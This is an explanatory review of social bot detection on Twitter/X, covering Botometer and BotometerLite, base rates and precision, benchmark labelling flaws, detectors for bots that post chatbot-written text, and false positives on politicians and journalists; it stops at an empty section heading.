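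A single tree tends to memorise its training accounts. A random forest reduces this problem by growing each tree on a different random sample of accounts and limiting each question to a few randomly chosen features, so that the trees make different mistakes. Varol and colleagues used 100 trees. If 45 labelled the branch a bot because of its repetitive notices, and 55 labelled it human because of its profile and irregular hours, its bot score would be 0.45.

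### From a score to a probability

A score of 0.45 means that 45% of the forest's trees classed the account as a bot, and it takes no account of how rare bots are. Varol and colleagues first trained the forest on about 15,000 bots and 16,000 people, a higher proportion of bots than anyone would expect on Twitter. Users so often read the score as a probability that the developers changed how they presented it, as they recount in the 2024 handbook chapter *Social Bots* (not the 2017 paper of the same title). From version 3, released in 2018, the website showed scores from 0 to 5 and gave each account a "complete automation probability" (CAP).

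The CAP applies Bayes' theorem. Write S for the account's score and P(bot) for the assumed base rate:

P(bot | S) = P(bot) × P(S | bot) / P(S)

Here P(S | bot) is how common the score is among bots, and P(S) is how common it is among all accounts, which in turn depends on the base rate:

P(S) = P(S | bot) × P(bot) + P(S | human) × (1 − P(bot))

The developers estimated how common each score is among bots and among people by fitting smooth curves to the training data. They assumed a base rate of 15%, the top of a published range of 9% to 15%.

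Suppose a score is ten times as common among the training bots as among the training humans. The odds that a random account is a bot start at 15 to 85, and the score raises them to 150 to 85, which is a CAP of 64%. If only 5% of the accounts in a study were bots, the same score would give odds of 50 to 95, or a probability of 34%.

Researchers who have a better estimate of their own base rate can correct the CAP by dividing its odds by 15/85 and multiplying by the odds for the new base rate. In a population with 5% bots, a CAP of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes about 73% (odds of 2.7 to 1). This only works if people and bots in the study get scores like those of the people and bots in the training data.

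The tutorial defines the CAP slightly differently, as the probability that an account with a given score *or higher* is a bot. In Yang and colleagues' example, a raw score of 0.96 has a CAP of 90%, so 10% of the accounts at or above 0.96 are human. They wrongly call this "a false positive rate of 10%". The 10% is one minus precision, and the false positive rate in this example is much lower.

Suppose a sample has 150 bots and 850 people, and half of the bots score above 0.96. If 90% of the accounts above 0.96 are bots, those 75 bots come with about 8 people, and the false positive rate is about 1%. A classifier with an actual false positive rate of 10% would flag 85 people along with the same 75 bots. Anyone who uses the tutorial's advice to choose a threshold should therefore read its figure as describing the flagged accounts, and only at a 15% base rate.

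### Version 4 and BotometerLite

Versions 1 to 3 of Botometer treated all bots as one class. In *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020) explain why this works badly on unfamiliar bots. They trained random forests on one labelled collection of accounts and tested them on others. Human accounts received low bot scores in almost every test, but so did many bots when the training collection contained bots of another type.

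The features that identify a bot depend on its purpose. In one collection, the most useful feature for recognising ordinary spambots was how much their use of adjectives varied. For social spambots, which tend to praise or attack political candidates, it was how much the emotional intensity of their posts varied. For fake followers, which vendors sell to inflate a customer's audience, it was the ratio of accounts followed to followers. When a single forest is trained on all these types, those with the most training examples have the most influence on how the trees split the data.

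Version 4, which the team released in September 2020, therefore had one forest for each of six types of bot: fake followers, spammers, self-declared bots, accounts that fake grassroots political support, financial bots and other bots. The team trained each forest on bots of its type and an equal number of human accounts, and kept the older, general forest to detect humans.

To combine the forests, the program compared the highest score from any specialised forest with one minus the general forest's score. If the specialised score was larger, the account received it; otherwise the account kept its general score. Suppose the general forest gave our party branch 0.30, which counts as 0.70 in favour of a human. With a highest specialised score of 0.69, the branch would keep its 0.30, but with 0.71 it would get 0.71. A couple of extra templated posts could move the branch from 0.30 to 0.71. This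 rule is why version 4 scores pile up near the two ends of the scale, and it is one reason the tutorial warns against comparing scores from different versions.

The change made Botometer much better at detecting bots, but not at avoiding false positives. Across six test collections, average sensitivity rose from 42% to 84% and precision from 52% to 64%, although two of the collections contained bots from the new version's training data. On a combined test of 9,432 bots and 8,862 people, sensitivity rose from 77% to 86% and precision stayed at 70%. These figures imply that version 4 flagged about 39% of the people in that test, compared with about 35% for version 3. At those error rates, if 15% of accounts were bots, about seven in ten flagged accounts would be human.

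The new design was also easier to update. When a new type of bot appeared, the developers could add a forest for it without changing the others. In their test, a new forest needed fewer labelled accounts to learn an unfamiliar collection than a retrained version 3 did.

The full Botometer was slow because Twitter let each user download posts and mentions for at most 43,200 accounts a day. *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) describes BotometerLite, which uses 20 features from the profile alone. Twitter allowed 8.6 million profile look-ups a day. Some features are counts, such as posts, followers and likes, and others are those counts divided by the account's age. Another measures how plausible the handle is, based on how often each pair of characters occurs in two million real handles, so a handle like "xq7vkz2p" gets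 a low value.

Twitter also supplied every post with its author's profile as it stood when the researcher collected the post. BotometerLite can therefore score an archive collected in 2016 using the 2016 profiles, including those of accounts that Twitter has since suspended. The full Botometer could only score an account as it was on the day of the query.

Yang and colleagues trained BotometerLite on five of eight available collections. Some collections were so inconsistent with each other that a random forest trained on one did worse than chance on another, so they tried all 247 usable combinations and kept the one that did best overall. BotometerLite ranked accounts much better than the full Botometer of the time on two unseen collections, about as well on a third, and clearly worse on a fourth, where its AUC was 0.60 against Botometer's 0.71. On 100,000 random accounts, the two tools'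 rankings had a correlation of only 0.60, so a finding that depends on one tool may not hold with the other.

BotometerLite also treats a verified account as more likely to be human. That made sense in 2019, but Twitter began selling blue checkmarks in 2022. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues point out that even before then, a similar tool, tweetbotornot2, tended to give low bot scores to automated accounts with a checkmark, such as @twittersupport.

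### Groups and networks

A well-made bot can look ordinary on its own but still be detectable because it acts in step with other accounts. Group detectors measure how similar accounts are to one another, and need no labelled examples. According to the survey *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), DeBot, a system from the University of New Mexico, looks for accounts whose activity is unusually highly correlated. Other detectors compare the wording of posts, the order in which accounts post and retweet, or which accounts they follow.

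Matching posting times can be evidence that two accounts have the same operator. If two people each post 20 times a day at random minutes, they will post in the same minute about twice a week. Two accounts that post in the same minute 18 times out of 20 every day almost certainly have the same operator. Finding such pairs takes a lot of computing, because 100,000 accounts make about five billion pairs.

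Group detectors can pick up coordinated accounts that aren't automated. They might flag paid trolls who work from a shared schedule, whom a bot classifier would rightly pass over, or 200 local party branches that all copy the same notice from headquarters. They also find only the kind of similarity they measure, and only if the researcher has collected enough of the group to compare. If a small sample includes only one of an operator's accounts, the detector has nothing to match it with.

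In *TwiBot-22*, Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) tested 35 detection methods on nine datasets. One, a group detector from 2016 that compares accounts' sequences of actions, labelled 37.0%, 33.5% and 47.8% of accounts correctly on the three datasets where it could run. Labelling every account human would have been correct for about 37%, 24% and 44%, so the detector seems to have missed most of the bots. The actions of many of those bots may not have matched those of others in the dataset.

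A graph neural network treats each account as a point in a network, linked to other accounts by follows, retweets and other interactions. Each account starts with a list of numbers that describes its profile and posts. In each round of calculation, the model updates an account's numbers by mixing in those of the accounts it is linked to, with weights learned from labelled examples. After two rounds, the numbers also reflect the neighbours' neighbours. Some designs learn separate weights for different kinds of link, such as following and being followed, because a bot can follow anyone but has a harder time getting real people to follow it back.

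Graph methods, which use the links between accounts as well as profiles and posts, did best in Feng and colleagues' comparison, though most of their accuracy came from the profiles and posts. The most accurate on TwiBot-22, their collection of a million accounts, was BotRGCN, at 79.7%. Removing its graph component lowered its accuracy to 75.4% and its F1 score for bots from 57.5% to 41.2%. Of the five other graph methods in the same test, one lost 3.8 points of accuracy, another lost 1.1, and the remaining three changed by half a point or less.

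These results are hard to interpret. Only 14% of the accounts in TwiBot-22 are bots, so unless the test portion had a much higher share, labelling every account human would be right 86% of the time, more often than any of the 35 methods. The labels also came partly from graph neural networks, which gives similar networks an advantage. Botometer scored 49.9%, but it was tested as the unmodified public service, whereas most of the other methods had trained on part of TwiBot-22.

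### Detectors built on language models

Language models can help to detect bots in two ways. The older way is to have a model turn an account's text into numbers for a classifier. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, a classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was 97.2% accurate on a 2017 collection but only 72.1% accurate on TwiBot-22. The other way is to have a model judge whether another model wrote the posts, which became important once bot operators could have a chatbot write every post.

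TRACE-Bot, the April 2026 design by Wang and colleagues, uses both an account's text and its pattern of activity. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, processes the text in the account's profile. Two programs that detect machine-written text, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, score each post, and TRACE-Bot takes the average, spread and extremes of those scores. It also encodes the account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a retweet and P for a reply, and measures how much a standard compression program can shrink it. An account that only retweets produces a string of Rs, which shrinks to almost nothing. A small neural network uses all of this to label the account.

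Wang and colleagues tested TRACE-Bot on two datasets. Fox8-23 has 1,140 real accounts that posted text from language models and 1,140 human accounts. BotSim-24 comes from a simulated social network and has 1,906 bots and 1,000 human accounts. TRACE-Bot correctly classified 98.46% of the test accounts from Fox8-23 and 97.50% of those from BotSim-24. It made 7 mistakes on the 456 Fox8-23 test accounts, compared with 9 for the best rival, so the two performed almost equally well on that dataset.

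When the researchers removed everything except the profile data, accuracy on Fox8-23 stayed at 98.46%, and on BotSim-24 it rose to 99.00%. The posts and the record of actions, which were meant to catch language models, added nothing measurable. The profile data may also have inflated the accuracy on Fox8-23. The human accounts in that dataset come from four older collections, dated 2017 to 2019, and the profile data include each account's creation date. As with Daouadi and colleagues' organisation classifier, the program may have partly learned which collection an account came from.

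*Account-history features for social bot detection in the era of large language models* (Katyal, 2026) argues for deliberately relying on profiles, because an operator can rewrite every post with a chatbot at almost no cost but cannot change when an account opened or easily gain real followers. Katyal trained random forests on 2,432 Twitter accounts from 2017 and 2018, 43% of them bots. The AUC was 0.977 with 24 profile and account-history features, 0.830 with 12 text features, and 0.981 with both sets.

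Katyal then altered the bots' posts to have as many links, hashtags and capital letters as people's posts. The AUC of the text classifier fell from 0.842 to 0.785 on the accounts held back for this test. The AUC of the account-history classifier did not change, because none of its features depend on the text. The experiment used no language model because, Katyal explains, no public collection of confirmed, hand-labelled accounts run by language models existed, although Fox8-23 comes close.

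The comparison also favours account history more than a current one would. The text features were weak because they were mostly counts, such as the number of links, taken from the profile description and a single post. In the collection, 46% of the people had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. These people were much more prominent than typical Twitter users, and the badge no longer separates people from bots as well. Operators can also buy old accounts with real followers, as Katyal acknowledges. The general argument is still good, and TRACE-Bot's results support it, but it leads back to a classifier much like BotometerLite, a random forest trained on profile data from before X sold checkmarks.

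### What still runs on X

All these methods need data from the platform, and X ended free access to its API in 2023. Indiana's team released a replacement, Botometer X, in June 2024. According to the notes for its Python package, *botometer*, the service looks up scores that the team calculated with the BotometerLite model from data collected before June 2023. Users no longer need a developer account with X, but accounts opened after the data was collected have no score, and an account that a spammer bought in 2025 still has its previous owner's score. Most studies of current events on X therefore can't use it.

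It is unclear whether Botometer can still score new data. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*, an undated catalogue entry, offers archived scores and new scores for user-supplied data. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Botometer* (2022), a directory entry last modified in July 2026, lists the project as "put to rest", though this may apply only to the live checker, since the entry links to an old address for the tool. *Archived Projects*, a page from the university's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe), lists two related Indiana tools, BotAmp and BotSlayer, as unavailable.

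Even a researcher with a working copy of Botometer version 4 would have to pay for its input. X now charges $0.005 to read a post, according to Archivarix's *X API v2 (official)*. The 200 posts that Botometer needed would cost $1 per account, or $10,000 for 10,000 accounts, not counting mentions. Researchers would have to pay for Humanizr's input too. Graph methods also need each account's links and its neighbours' profiles, so they are practical mainly for existing datasets.

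Group detectors remain usable because they can run on whatever posts a researcher has bought for the study, as do forests that use only profile data. The features of BotometerLite are public, as are Katyal's code and TRACE-Bot's, and the training collections behind Botometer are in an open repository. However, those collections cover Twitter only up to 2020, and the real accounts in Fox8-23 date from 2023 at the latest. For accounts unlike those in the training data, the Indiana team recommends in *Social Bots* that researchers label a batch of accounts from the population under study and train a new classifier on them.

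## Where the labels come from and why test scores mislead

The Indiana team recommends labelling a fresh batch of accounts, but nobody outside the platform can be certain which accounts are bots. Even Twitter's own staff found this hard. In *How do you tell if someone on Twitter is a person or a robot?*, Twitter explained that its staff had to work out whether an account was automated, belonged to a person paid to behave like a bot, or belonged to a person who merely resembled one.

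Researchers therefore collect accounts that are probably bots and accounts that are probably human, label them accordingly, and treat the labels as the ground truth. But every way of collecting accounts favours certain kinds, and a classifier can score well by learning to recognise those kinds, whether or not they have anything to do with automation.

### Stand-ins for the truth

*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers collected the most widely used sets of labelled accounts. One of the oldest methods is the honeypot, an account set up to attract spammers. A collection published in 2011 contains about 22,000 accounts caught this way over seven months. Very few of the spammers had opened their accounts more than a month before the collection began, probably because Twitter suspended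 such accounts quickly. A classifier trained on them learns to label new accounts as bots, including those of people who have just joined.

Other researchers bought fake followers from online vendors. These labels are fairly reliable, since hardly any real people sell themselves as followers. But the accounts exist only to inflate follower counts, so a classifier trained on them can learn to recognise lopsided follower numbers but learns very little about bots that argue over elections.

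Some bots are openly automated. One collection lists harmless accounts that post computer-generated art or announce world holidays. Their makers had no reason to make them seem human, so a classifier could find all of them and still miss the social bots that disinformation researchers look for.

Researchers also need examples of people. Some used verified celebrities, who have huge audiences and often staff, so an ordinary person with 40 followers looks less human by comparison. Another team used accounts that had followed its project, @TheFakeProject, and passed a CAPTCHA. In a collection from 2013, the bots are accounts that posted links to known malicious sites and the humans are accounts that did not. This tests for spam, so it would label a bot human if it posted no such links, and label a person a bot if their account was hijacked for a day and used to post them.

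Suspension by Twitter is another stand-in, used in the study of cyber threat reports described in the first section. But Twitter also suspended people for abuse, and it could suspend only the bots it caught. A classifier trained on suspensions learns to imitate Twitter's enforcement, including what it misses.

### People as judges

Most collections depend on people to look at accounts and label them. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) give one of the fullest descriptions of this process in *TwiBot-20*. They started from 40 well-known accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sport, then traced follower and following links up to three steps out. Five workers recruited through Appen, a company that supplies people for small online tasks, judged each account. The team discarded the judgements of workers who got more than a fifth of the test questions wrong.

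If four of the five workers agreed, their answer became the label. The team sent direct messages to the remaining accounts and read any replies. It then examined the accounts still in doubt and discarded those it could not agree on. It labelled every verified account human, whatever the workers answered. This left 11,826 labelled accounts, 56% of them bots.

Workers had instructions to look for signs such as repeated posts, irrelevant links and a "lack of pertinence and originality". An unoriginal person who reposts a lot fits much of that description. Removing disputed accounts also makes the collection easier to classify than Twitter, as it did for the McGill organisation labels.

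Annotators' politics may also affect their judgments. For *Disagree?* (2021), the psychologist Magdalena Wischnewski and three colleagues showed 151 people 24 invented Twitter profiles. The profiles looked human, automated or ambiguous, and each either shared or opposed the participant's politics. The researchers predicted that people would think accounts they disagreed with were bots.

Wischnewski (2022) explains in her doctoral thesis, *Misinformation on social media*, that the prediction failed for the participants as a whole. People could generally tell the human-looking profiles from the automated ones, and whether they agreed with a profile made no significant difference. The bias appeared only among younger participants who had come across social bots before and spent more time on social media. This subgroup effect deserves some caution because it appeared after the main prediction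 failed. Summaries tend to omit that the bias was limited to a subgroup. Vierjahn (2021), writing for Wischnewski's university in *Don't Agree?*, describes it as general, and Hays and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that annotators are systematically biased.

Other studies make the general claim more plausible. In a later experiment by Wischnewski and others, 223 American Twitter users viewed 18 profiles and did tend to see those that shared their politics as more human. *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (2020), with 656 participants, found that Republicans were worse at telling bots from people and that conservative profiles caused more confusion. *Not our kind of crowd!* reports two more recent studies of the American electorate, which also found that partisanship distorts people's ability to identify bots.

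This subgroup is worrying because annotators probably belong to it. The TwiBot-20 workers had to be active Twitter users, and researchers who know a lot about bots labelled many other collections themselves. Wischnewski suggests that experienced users may call an account a bot as an insult, without really believing it. Someone paid to label accounts carefully might not do that, so the bias could be smaller in annotation work than in the experiment.

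### From 1,000 judgments to a million labels

Hand annotation is slow, so Feng and colleagues had people judge only 1,000 of the million accounts in TwiBot-22. They collected the accounts by starting from that of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and spreading outwards through followers and followed accounts. At each step they deliberately included accounts with extreme values, such as very many or very few followers. Nearly one account in ten had a checkmark, so the collection is far from a random sample of Twitter.

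The annotators were 17 researchers from their own group. Five of them judged each of the 1,000 accounts, and the majority decided. The team then set 200 accounts aside for testing and used the other 800 to label everything else, in four steps:

1. They wrote eight simple rules based on things like spam keywords and verified status, and trained seven classifiers on the 800 accounts.
2. They ran the rules and classifiers on the whole collection, and dropped the 40% of each classifier's predictions that were least certain.
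3. They combined the remaining votes with Snorkel, a program that estimates how far to trust each voter from how the voters agree and disagree.
4. They trained a small neural network on Snorkel's output and took its answers as the final labels.

The final labels matched the experts' on 181 of the 200 test accounts (90.5%). Feng and colleagues present this as a clear improvement on TwiBot-20, where they had required 80% accuracy of the workers. But only 14% of the million accounts ended up labelled as bots. If the test accounts had the same share of bots, labelling them all human would have matched the experts on about 172, about nine fewer than the full procedure did.

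If 9.5% of the labels across the whole collection are wrong, that is 95,000 wrong labels in a dataset with 140,000 bots. The experts' judgments are also only the best guess available. A detector's score on TwiBot-22 mostly measures how often it agrees with a small neural network that learned, indirectly, from 800 expert judgments.

### How far one question goes

Hays and colleagues wanted to know how much a classifier has to learn about bots to do well on such data. They took eleven collections, dating from 2011 to 2020, that several published detectors had used. For each, they trained a single decision tree (described in the previous section), limited to four yes-or-no questions per account, and compared it with the best published result they could find for that collection.

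Ten of the collections had a published result. The small decision tree came within five percentage points of the best model's accuracy on seven of them, and within ten on two more. On the tenth, a set of Italian accounts that retweet suspiciously, it was 22 points behind. The best model there used the time between retweets, which Hays and colleagues did not have, and the set's creators had used that same timing to identify its bots.

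A deep neural network had achieved an essentially perfect score on a 2017 collection that is one of the most used in the field. Hays and colleagues got 98% accuracy on it just by checking whether an account had used the word "earthquake". The human accounts came from an earlier Italian project on natural disasters. Its researchers had found people who posted about earthquakes and sent them an automated question, and those who answered sensibly went into the collection as genuine users. The same earthquake check would label an automated earthquake alert as human and most people as bots. Another single check worked equally well on the collection.

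In TwiBot-20, checking only whether Twitter had verified an account gave 82% accuracy, compared with 87% for the best model. The check worked this well because the dataset labelled every verified account human. On the honeypot collection, two questions about each account were enough for 91% accuracy, and an important one concerned its creation date.

Hays and colleagues acknowledge that these trees would be useless on Twitter at large. They built them to show that simple models can score highly on these collections. To test whether larger models generalise better, they trained random forests of 100 trees on one collection and tested them on each of the others. The forests used four numbers that nearly every collection includes: followers, accounts followed, posts and the number of lists an account is on. Most did no better than guessing on a collection they hadn't seen, and some did worse.

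They also trained a forest on all the collections but one and tested it on the one left out. The table gives the balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and does not depend on the share of bots. Guessing scores 50%. The table leaves out the eleventh collection because it is mostly a mixture of others.

| Collection | Most questions the small tree asked | Small tree, tested on the same collection | Forest trained on the other collections |
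|---|---|---|---|
| Spammers caught by honeypots (2011) | 2 | 90% | 57% |
| Accounts that posted malicious links (2013) | 4 | 79% | 62% |
| Bought followers (2015) | 3 | 98% | 83% |
| Spambots and the "earthquake" users (2017) | 1 | 97% | 84% |
| Accounts sampled from Twitter's live stream (2017) | 3 | 76% | 52% |
| US midterm election hashtags (2018) | 1 | 95% | 77% |
| Accounts that post about shares (2018) | 3 | 80% | 56% |
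| Italian retweeters (2019) | 4 | 71% | 53% |
| Accounts Botometer's users reported as misjudged (2019) | 3 | 69% | 56% |
| TwiBot-20 (2020) | 1 | 80% | 55% |

The forests did well on only three unseen collections. Two of these contain the same bought followers, and Hays and colleagues think the third resembles them in how its creators gathered and labelled accounts.

The averages hide opposite kinds of error. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that the forest caught almost every bot in the malicious-links collection but also flagged about three-quarters of the people. In the collection from Twitter's live stream, it flagged few people but found only about one bot in seven. A researcher who applied either forest to new data would have to label some of it to find out which kind of error the forest was making.

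Botometer's developers had already addressed this problem in version 4, which has a separate random forest for each type of bot. Hays and colleagues tested that idea too. They trained a small decision tree to guess which of seven collections a spambot came from, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give about 14%. One group posted in Italian and another liked other people's posts, for example. A single yes-or-no question could separate two sets of bought followers. So even "spammer" seems too broad a type for one collection to represent.

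### The reply from the makers of the data

Cresci created several of the criticised collections, and Yang and Menczer helped build Botometer. Cresci and colleagues make four main objections in the July 2025 version of their paper on misconceptions in bot research.

They call the comparison unfair because it tests a trivial classifier on the collection it was fitted to, against complex models meant for general use. They add that verified status is a leak, since the creators of the data had used it to assign labels. This would be a strong objection if Hays and colleagues had recommended their trees as detectors, but they used them to find leaks, and verified status is one they found. Most of the published scores they compared against also seem to come from models trained on the same collection as the tree, so the comparison was fairer than the critics suggest.

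One operator creates and runs all the accounts in a botnet for one purpose, so they are bound to have something in common that ordinary users lack. Any collection of real bots will therefore look peculiar, and Cresci and colleagues think the people who compiled it should not be blamed for that. Nobody can collect every bot or draw a random sample of them, because operators hide and the number of botnets is unknown.

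That is probably right about the bots, but it does not explain why the earthquake question picks out the *human* accounts, which belonged to no botnet. Hays and colleagues could also predict which of six collections a human account came from, with a balanced accuracy of 43% against 17% for guessing. Human accounts do not share an operator, so these differences must come from how researchers collected them, which researchers can change. If every botnet does have its own peculiarities, a high score on known botnets is weak evidence that a classifier will detect the next one, which supports the practical conclusion of the argument's opponents.

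Cresci and colleagues also point out that Hays and colleagues tested only classifiers trained on labels, but drew conclusions about bot detection in general. This criticism is fair because the experiments don't show that group detectors fail, though measuring how well those detectors work still requires labels.

The last objection is that none of this is new. Several earlier papers, including one by Botometer's own developers, had indeed reported that detectors transfer badly. Cresci and colleagues write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem", and neither they nor Hays and colleagues claim that a score on one of these collections will hold elsewhere. Their disagreement is mainly about who is to blame and who reported the problem first.

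### Drift, and bots that write with chatbots

Labels also go out of date because of drift, the change over time in the accounts a classifier is used on, compared with those it was trained on. Cresci and colleagues warn that the accounts in a collection are usually a few years older than its publication date, and that many new detectors still train partly on old collections. A classifier that learned from TwiBot-20 to rely on the checkmark has been wrong to do so since Twitter started selling it in late 2022.

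Chatbots are a harder case because they change the text itself. In *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2023), Ferrara argued that detectors that rely on repetitive wording or limited vocabulary would struggle once an operator could produce varied and fluent posts at will.

The best evidence from real accounts is Yang and Menczer's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, also from 2023. They searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT used when refusing requests, and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it between October 2022 and April 2023. In a sample of 100, about three-quarters were probably people sharing ChatGPT's answers. But some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious news sites. Yang and Menczer found 1,140 accounts that did this and named them the fox8 botnet after one of the sites.

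These accounts looked ordinary individually. Most were more than seven years old, they had 74 followers on average, and they mixed original posts, replies and retweets with stolen selfies. Botometer detected almost none of them when the midpoint of its scale was the cutoff. They were easier to spot as a group because they followed and replied to one another far more than chance would explain.

Yang and Menczer then tried a detector of machine-written text that OpenAI had released that January. They scored each account by the average score of its posts and chose the threshold that worked best on the 1,140 bots and 1,140 human accounts, which gave an F1 of 0.84. The bots' scores lay close together and mostly well above the threshold, so the detector must have caught nearly all of them. If so, an F1 of 0.84 means that it also flagged about a third of the human accounts.

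The same detector did much worse on a random sample of accounts active in May 2023. Of the 1,986 with at least one suitable English post, it flagged 815, or 41%. Yang and Menczer checked the 250 with the highest scores by hand and found only a few suspicious ones. Many had posted only a word or two, and "amen" and "thank you" both scored as likely machine text. If 1% of accounts at the time were bots of this kind, a detector that caught nearly all of them and flagged a third of everyone else would have a precision of about 3%. The balanced test set had hidden this, as in the worked example in the first section.

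Later detectors have done far better on fox8. TRACE-Bot, the 2026 design by Wang and colleagues, classified nearly all of the test accounts correctly. Wang and colleagues argue that older methods fail on such bots because they rely too heavily on language. But TRACE-Bot had trained on other accounts from the same botnet, and Botometer had not. The age of the human accounts, already a possible giveaway in their profiles, may show in their posts too. Researchers collected those accounts years before ChatGPT existed, while the bots' posts come mostly from around the time of its release. Anything that dates a post, such as a mention of the pandemic, would help to separate the two groups, so a detector could score well partly by recognising when posts were written.

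Simulation avoids the problem of uncertain labels, because the researchers create the bots themselves. Ferrara recommended it, and several teams now do it. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) reports that graph-based detectors reached F1 scores of 60–70% on simulated bots driven by language models, compared with 85–95% on older datasets. However, the researchers designed those bots to have realistic social networks, which are what graph-based detectors examine. How closely real operators' bots resemble them is unknown.

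Real examples may become harder to find. Yang and Menczer caught fox8 only because its operator let ChatGPT's refusals go out as posts, and they expected later operators to filter such phrases out, which takes a few lines of code. If researchers collect bots by searching for these slips, they will get the bots of careless operators, and a detector that does well on those may do much worse on other bots.

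## Who is mistaken for a bot

Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by testing a classifier on accounts whose type nobody disputes. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) tests Botometer version 3, the latest at the time, in this way. It uses easy cases on purpose, because a tool that can't tell a member of parliament from an openly automated account is unlikely to do better on the accounts that researchers usually collect.

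### Politicians and openly automated accounts

The human accounts included 516 members of the German parliament and 502 members of the US Congress. For bots, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used 928 openly automated accounts, many of them from Botwiki, an online catalogue of creative Twitter bots, and 27 more that posted in German. They added 2,161 accounts that Varol and colleagues had labelled by hand for their 2017 paper, 699 of them as bots. Botometer's training data included these 2,161 accounts, which should have made it more accurate on them.

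A script requested the Botometer score of each of the 4,134 accounts every midnight from 3 March to 2 June 2019, which produced about 375,000 scores. The results below use Botometer's "universal" score, which ignores features that depend on English, averaged over the three months.

The AUC for all the accounts was 0.85. It was 0.93 for the American politicians and the 928 bots, and 0.77 for the German politicians and the same bots, so the whole difference between these two tests came from the German politicians' higher scores.

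Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the accounts to see what a researcher would get from these scores. They made populations of 100,000 with 15% bots, the base rate that the Indiana team assumes, and counted every account above 0.76 as a bot, a strict threshold from a study of social bots in a German election campaign.

| Accounts | AUC | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 59% | 20% |
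| German politicians and the 928 bots | 0.77 | 24% | 10% |

Even with a strict threshold, 41% of the accounts that Botometer flagged in the full collection were people, and it missed four in five bots. In the German test, three-quarters of the flagged accounts belonged to politicians.

The AUC did not show this because it does not depend on the base rate. Bots made up 40% of the original collection and 15% of the resampled one, and the AUC was 0.85 for both. The precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity at every threshold, does depend on the base rate, and the area under it fell from 0.77 to 0.50. By the precision formula, the published figures imply that Botometer flagged about 2.5% of the people as bots at the 0.76 threshold. With 40% bots, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 84%.

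The AUC also covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use. Suppose a bot scores 0.5 and a person scores 0.2. This pair raises the AUC because the bot ranks higher, but the bot goes undetected at a threshold of 0.76. When people far outnumber bots, only performance at the top of the scale matters, and the AUC is a poor measure of it.

The low sensitivity partly reflects the choice of bots, since accounts that post computer-generated poems have little in common with the spammers in much of Botometer's training data. But the figures imply that Botometer caught only about a third of Varol and colleagues' bots, even though it had been trained on them.

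The CAP, Botometer's estimate of the probability that an account is a bot, did not help much. With a threshold of 25%, used in an earlier study of reactions to mass shootings, precision was 55% and sensitivity 29% for all accounts, and 30% and 18% in the German test.

This test would be hard to repeat fairly on version 4 because, according to Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues, the Indiana team trained it partly on the bots from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's study. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that version 4 performs better overall, but think its training data for other languages are still inadequate and its scores may still change over time.

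### Scores that change from day to day

The accounts were also scored daily, and their classification sometimes changed. The table gives the share of accounts in each group that scored above the threshold on at least one day and below it on at least one other.

| Accounts | Crossed a bot score of 0.76 | Crossed a CAP of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| The 928 bots | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| German-language bots | 22.2% | 33.3% |
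| Bots labelled by Varol and colleagues | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| German politicians | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| People labelled by Varol and colleagues | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| US politicians | 0.6% | 1.0% |

About 10% of the 928 bots had an average score above 0.76, but 27% scored above it at some point. Two researchers who each scored them once, one in March and the other in May, could therefore publish quite different lists. The scores probably varied because Botometer relied on recent posts and mentions, which changed whenever someone posted.

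Changes in bot scores matter most for studies that name accounts or follow particular ones over time. They affect estimates of the total number of bots less, because accounts that rise above the threshold partly offset those that fall below it, but the total still includes all the false positives.

### Nobel laureates and news agency staff

Florian Gallwitz, a computer scientist, and Michael Kreil, a data journalist, ran similar tests on lists of people they knew to be real. They counted an account as a bot if it scored above the middle of Botometer's scale, the usual threshold. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), they report that Botometer flagged 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter in April 2018 and 0.4% in May 2019.

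Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the Indiana team had added members of Congress to the training data as examples of humans. The change to version 3, also in 2018, may have contributed. If Gallwitz and Kreil are right, the AUC of 0.93 for American politicians overstates Botometer's accuracy, because Rauchfleisch and Kaiser collected their scores that same spring. Botometer would then have improved on these accounts without necessarily improving on others.

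Botometer flagged much larger shares of other groups as bots in May 2019: 10.5% of accounts related to NASA, 12% of Nobel laureates, 14% of a list of female directors, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 21.9% of staff at UN Women. The highest share was 35.9%, for the staff of dpa, the German news agency.

Some of these groups are small. *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, a 2019 opinion piece by Gallwitz and Kreil, reports on 68 Nobel laureates, so the difference between 10% and 14% is only a few accounts. The dpa figure is harder to dismiss, since the piece reports a rate of 33% for 396 accounts. It also reports that Botometer flagged 60 of 515 members of the German parliament (12%), compared with about 5% at Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's stricter threshold.

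At the same threshold, Botometer also misclassified 36% of a set of bots listed by *New Scientist* and 60.7% of those from Botwiki as human.

Tests on accounts known to belong to people measure the false positive rate for the kinds of people tested. As Gallwitz and Kreil acknowledge, they can't be used to work out what share of the accounts flagged in a study are bots. For that, somebody has to look at the flagged accounts.

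### Checking flagged accounts by hand

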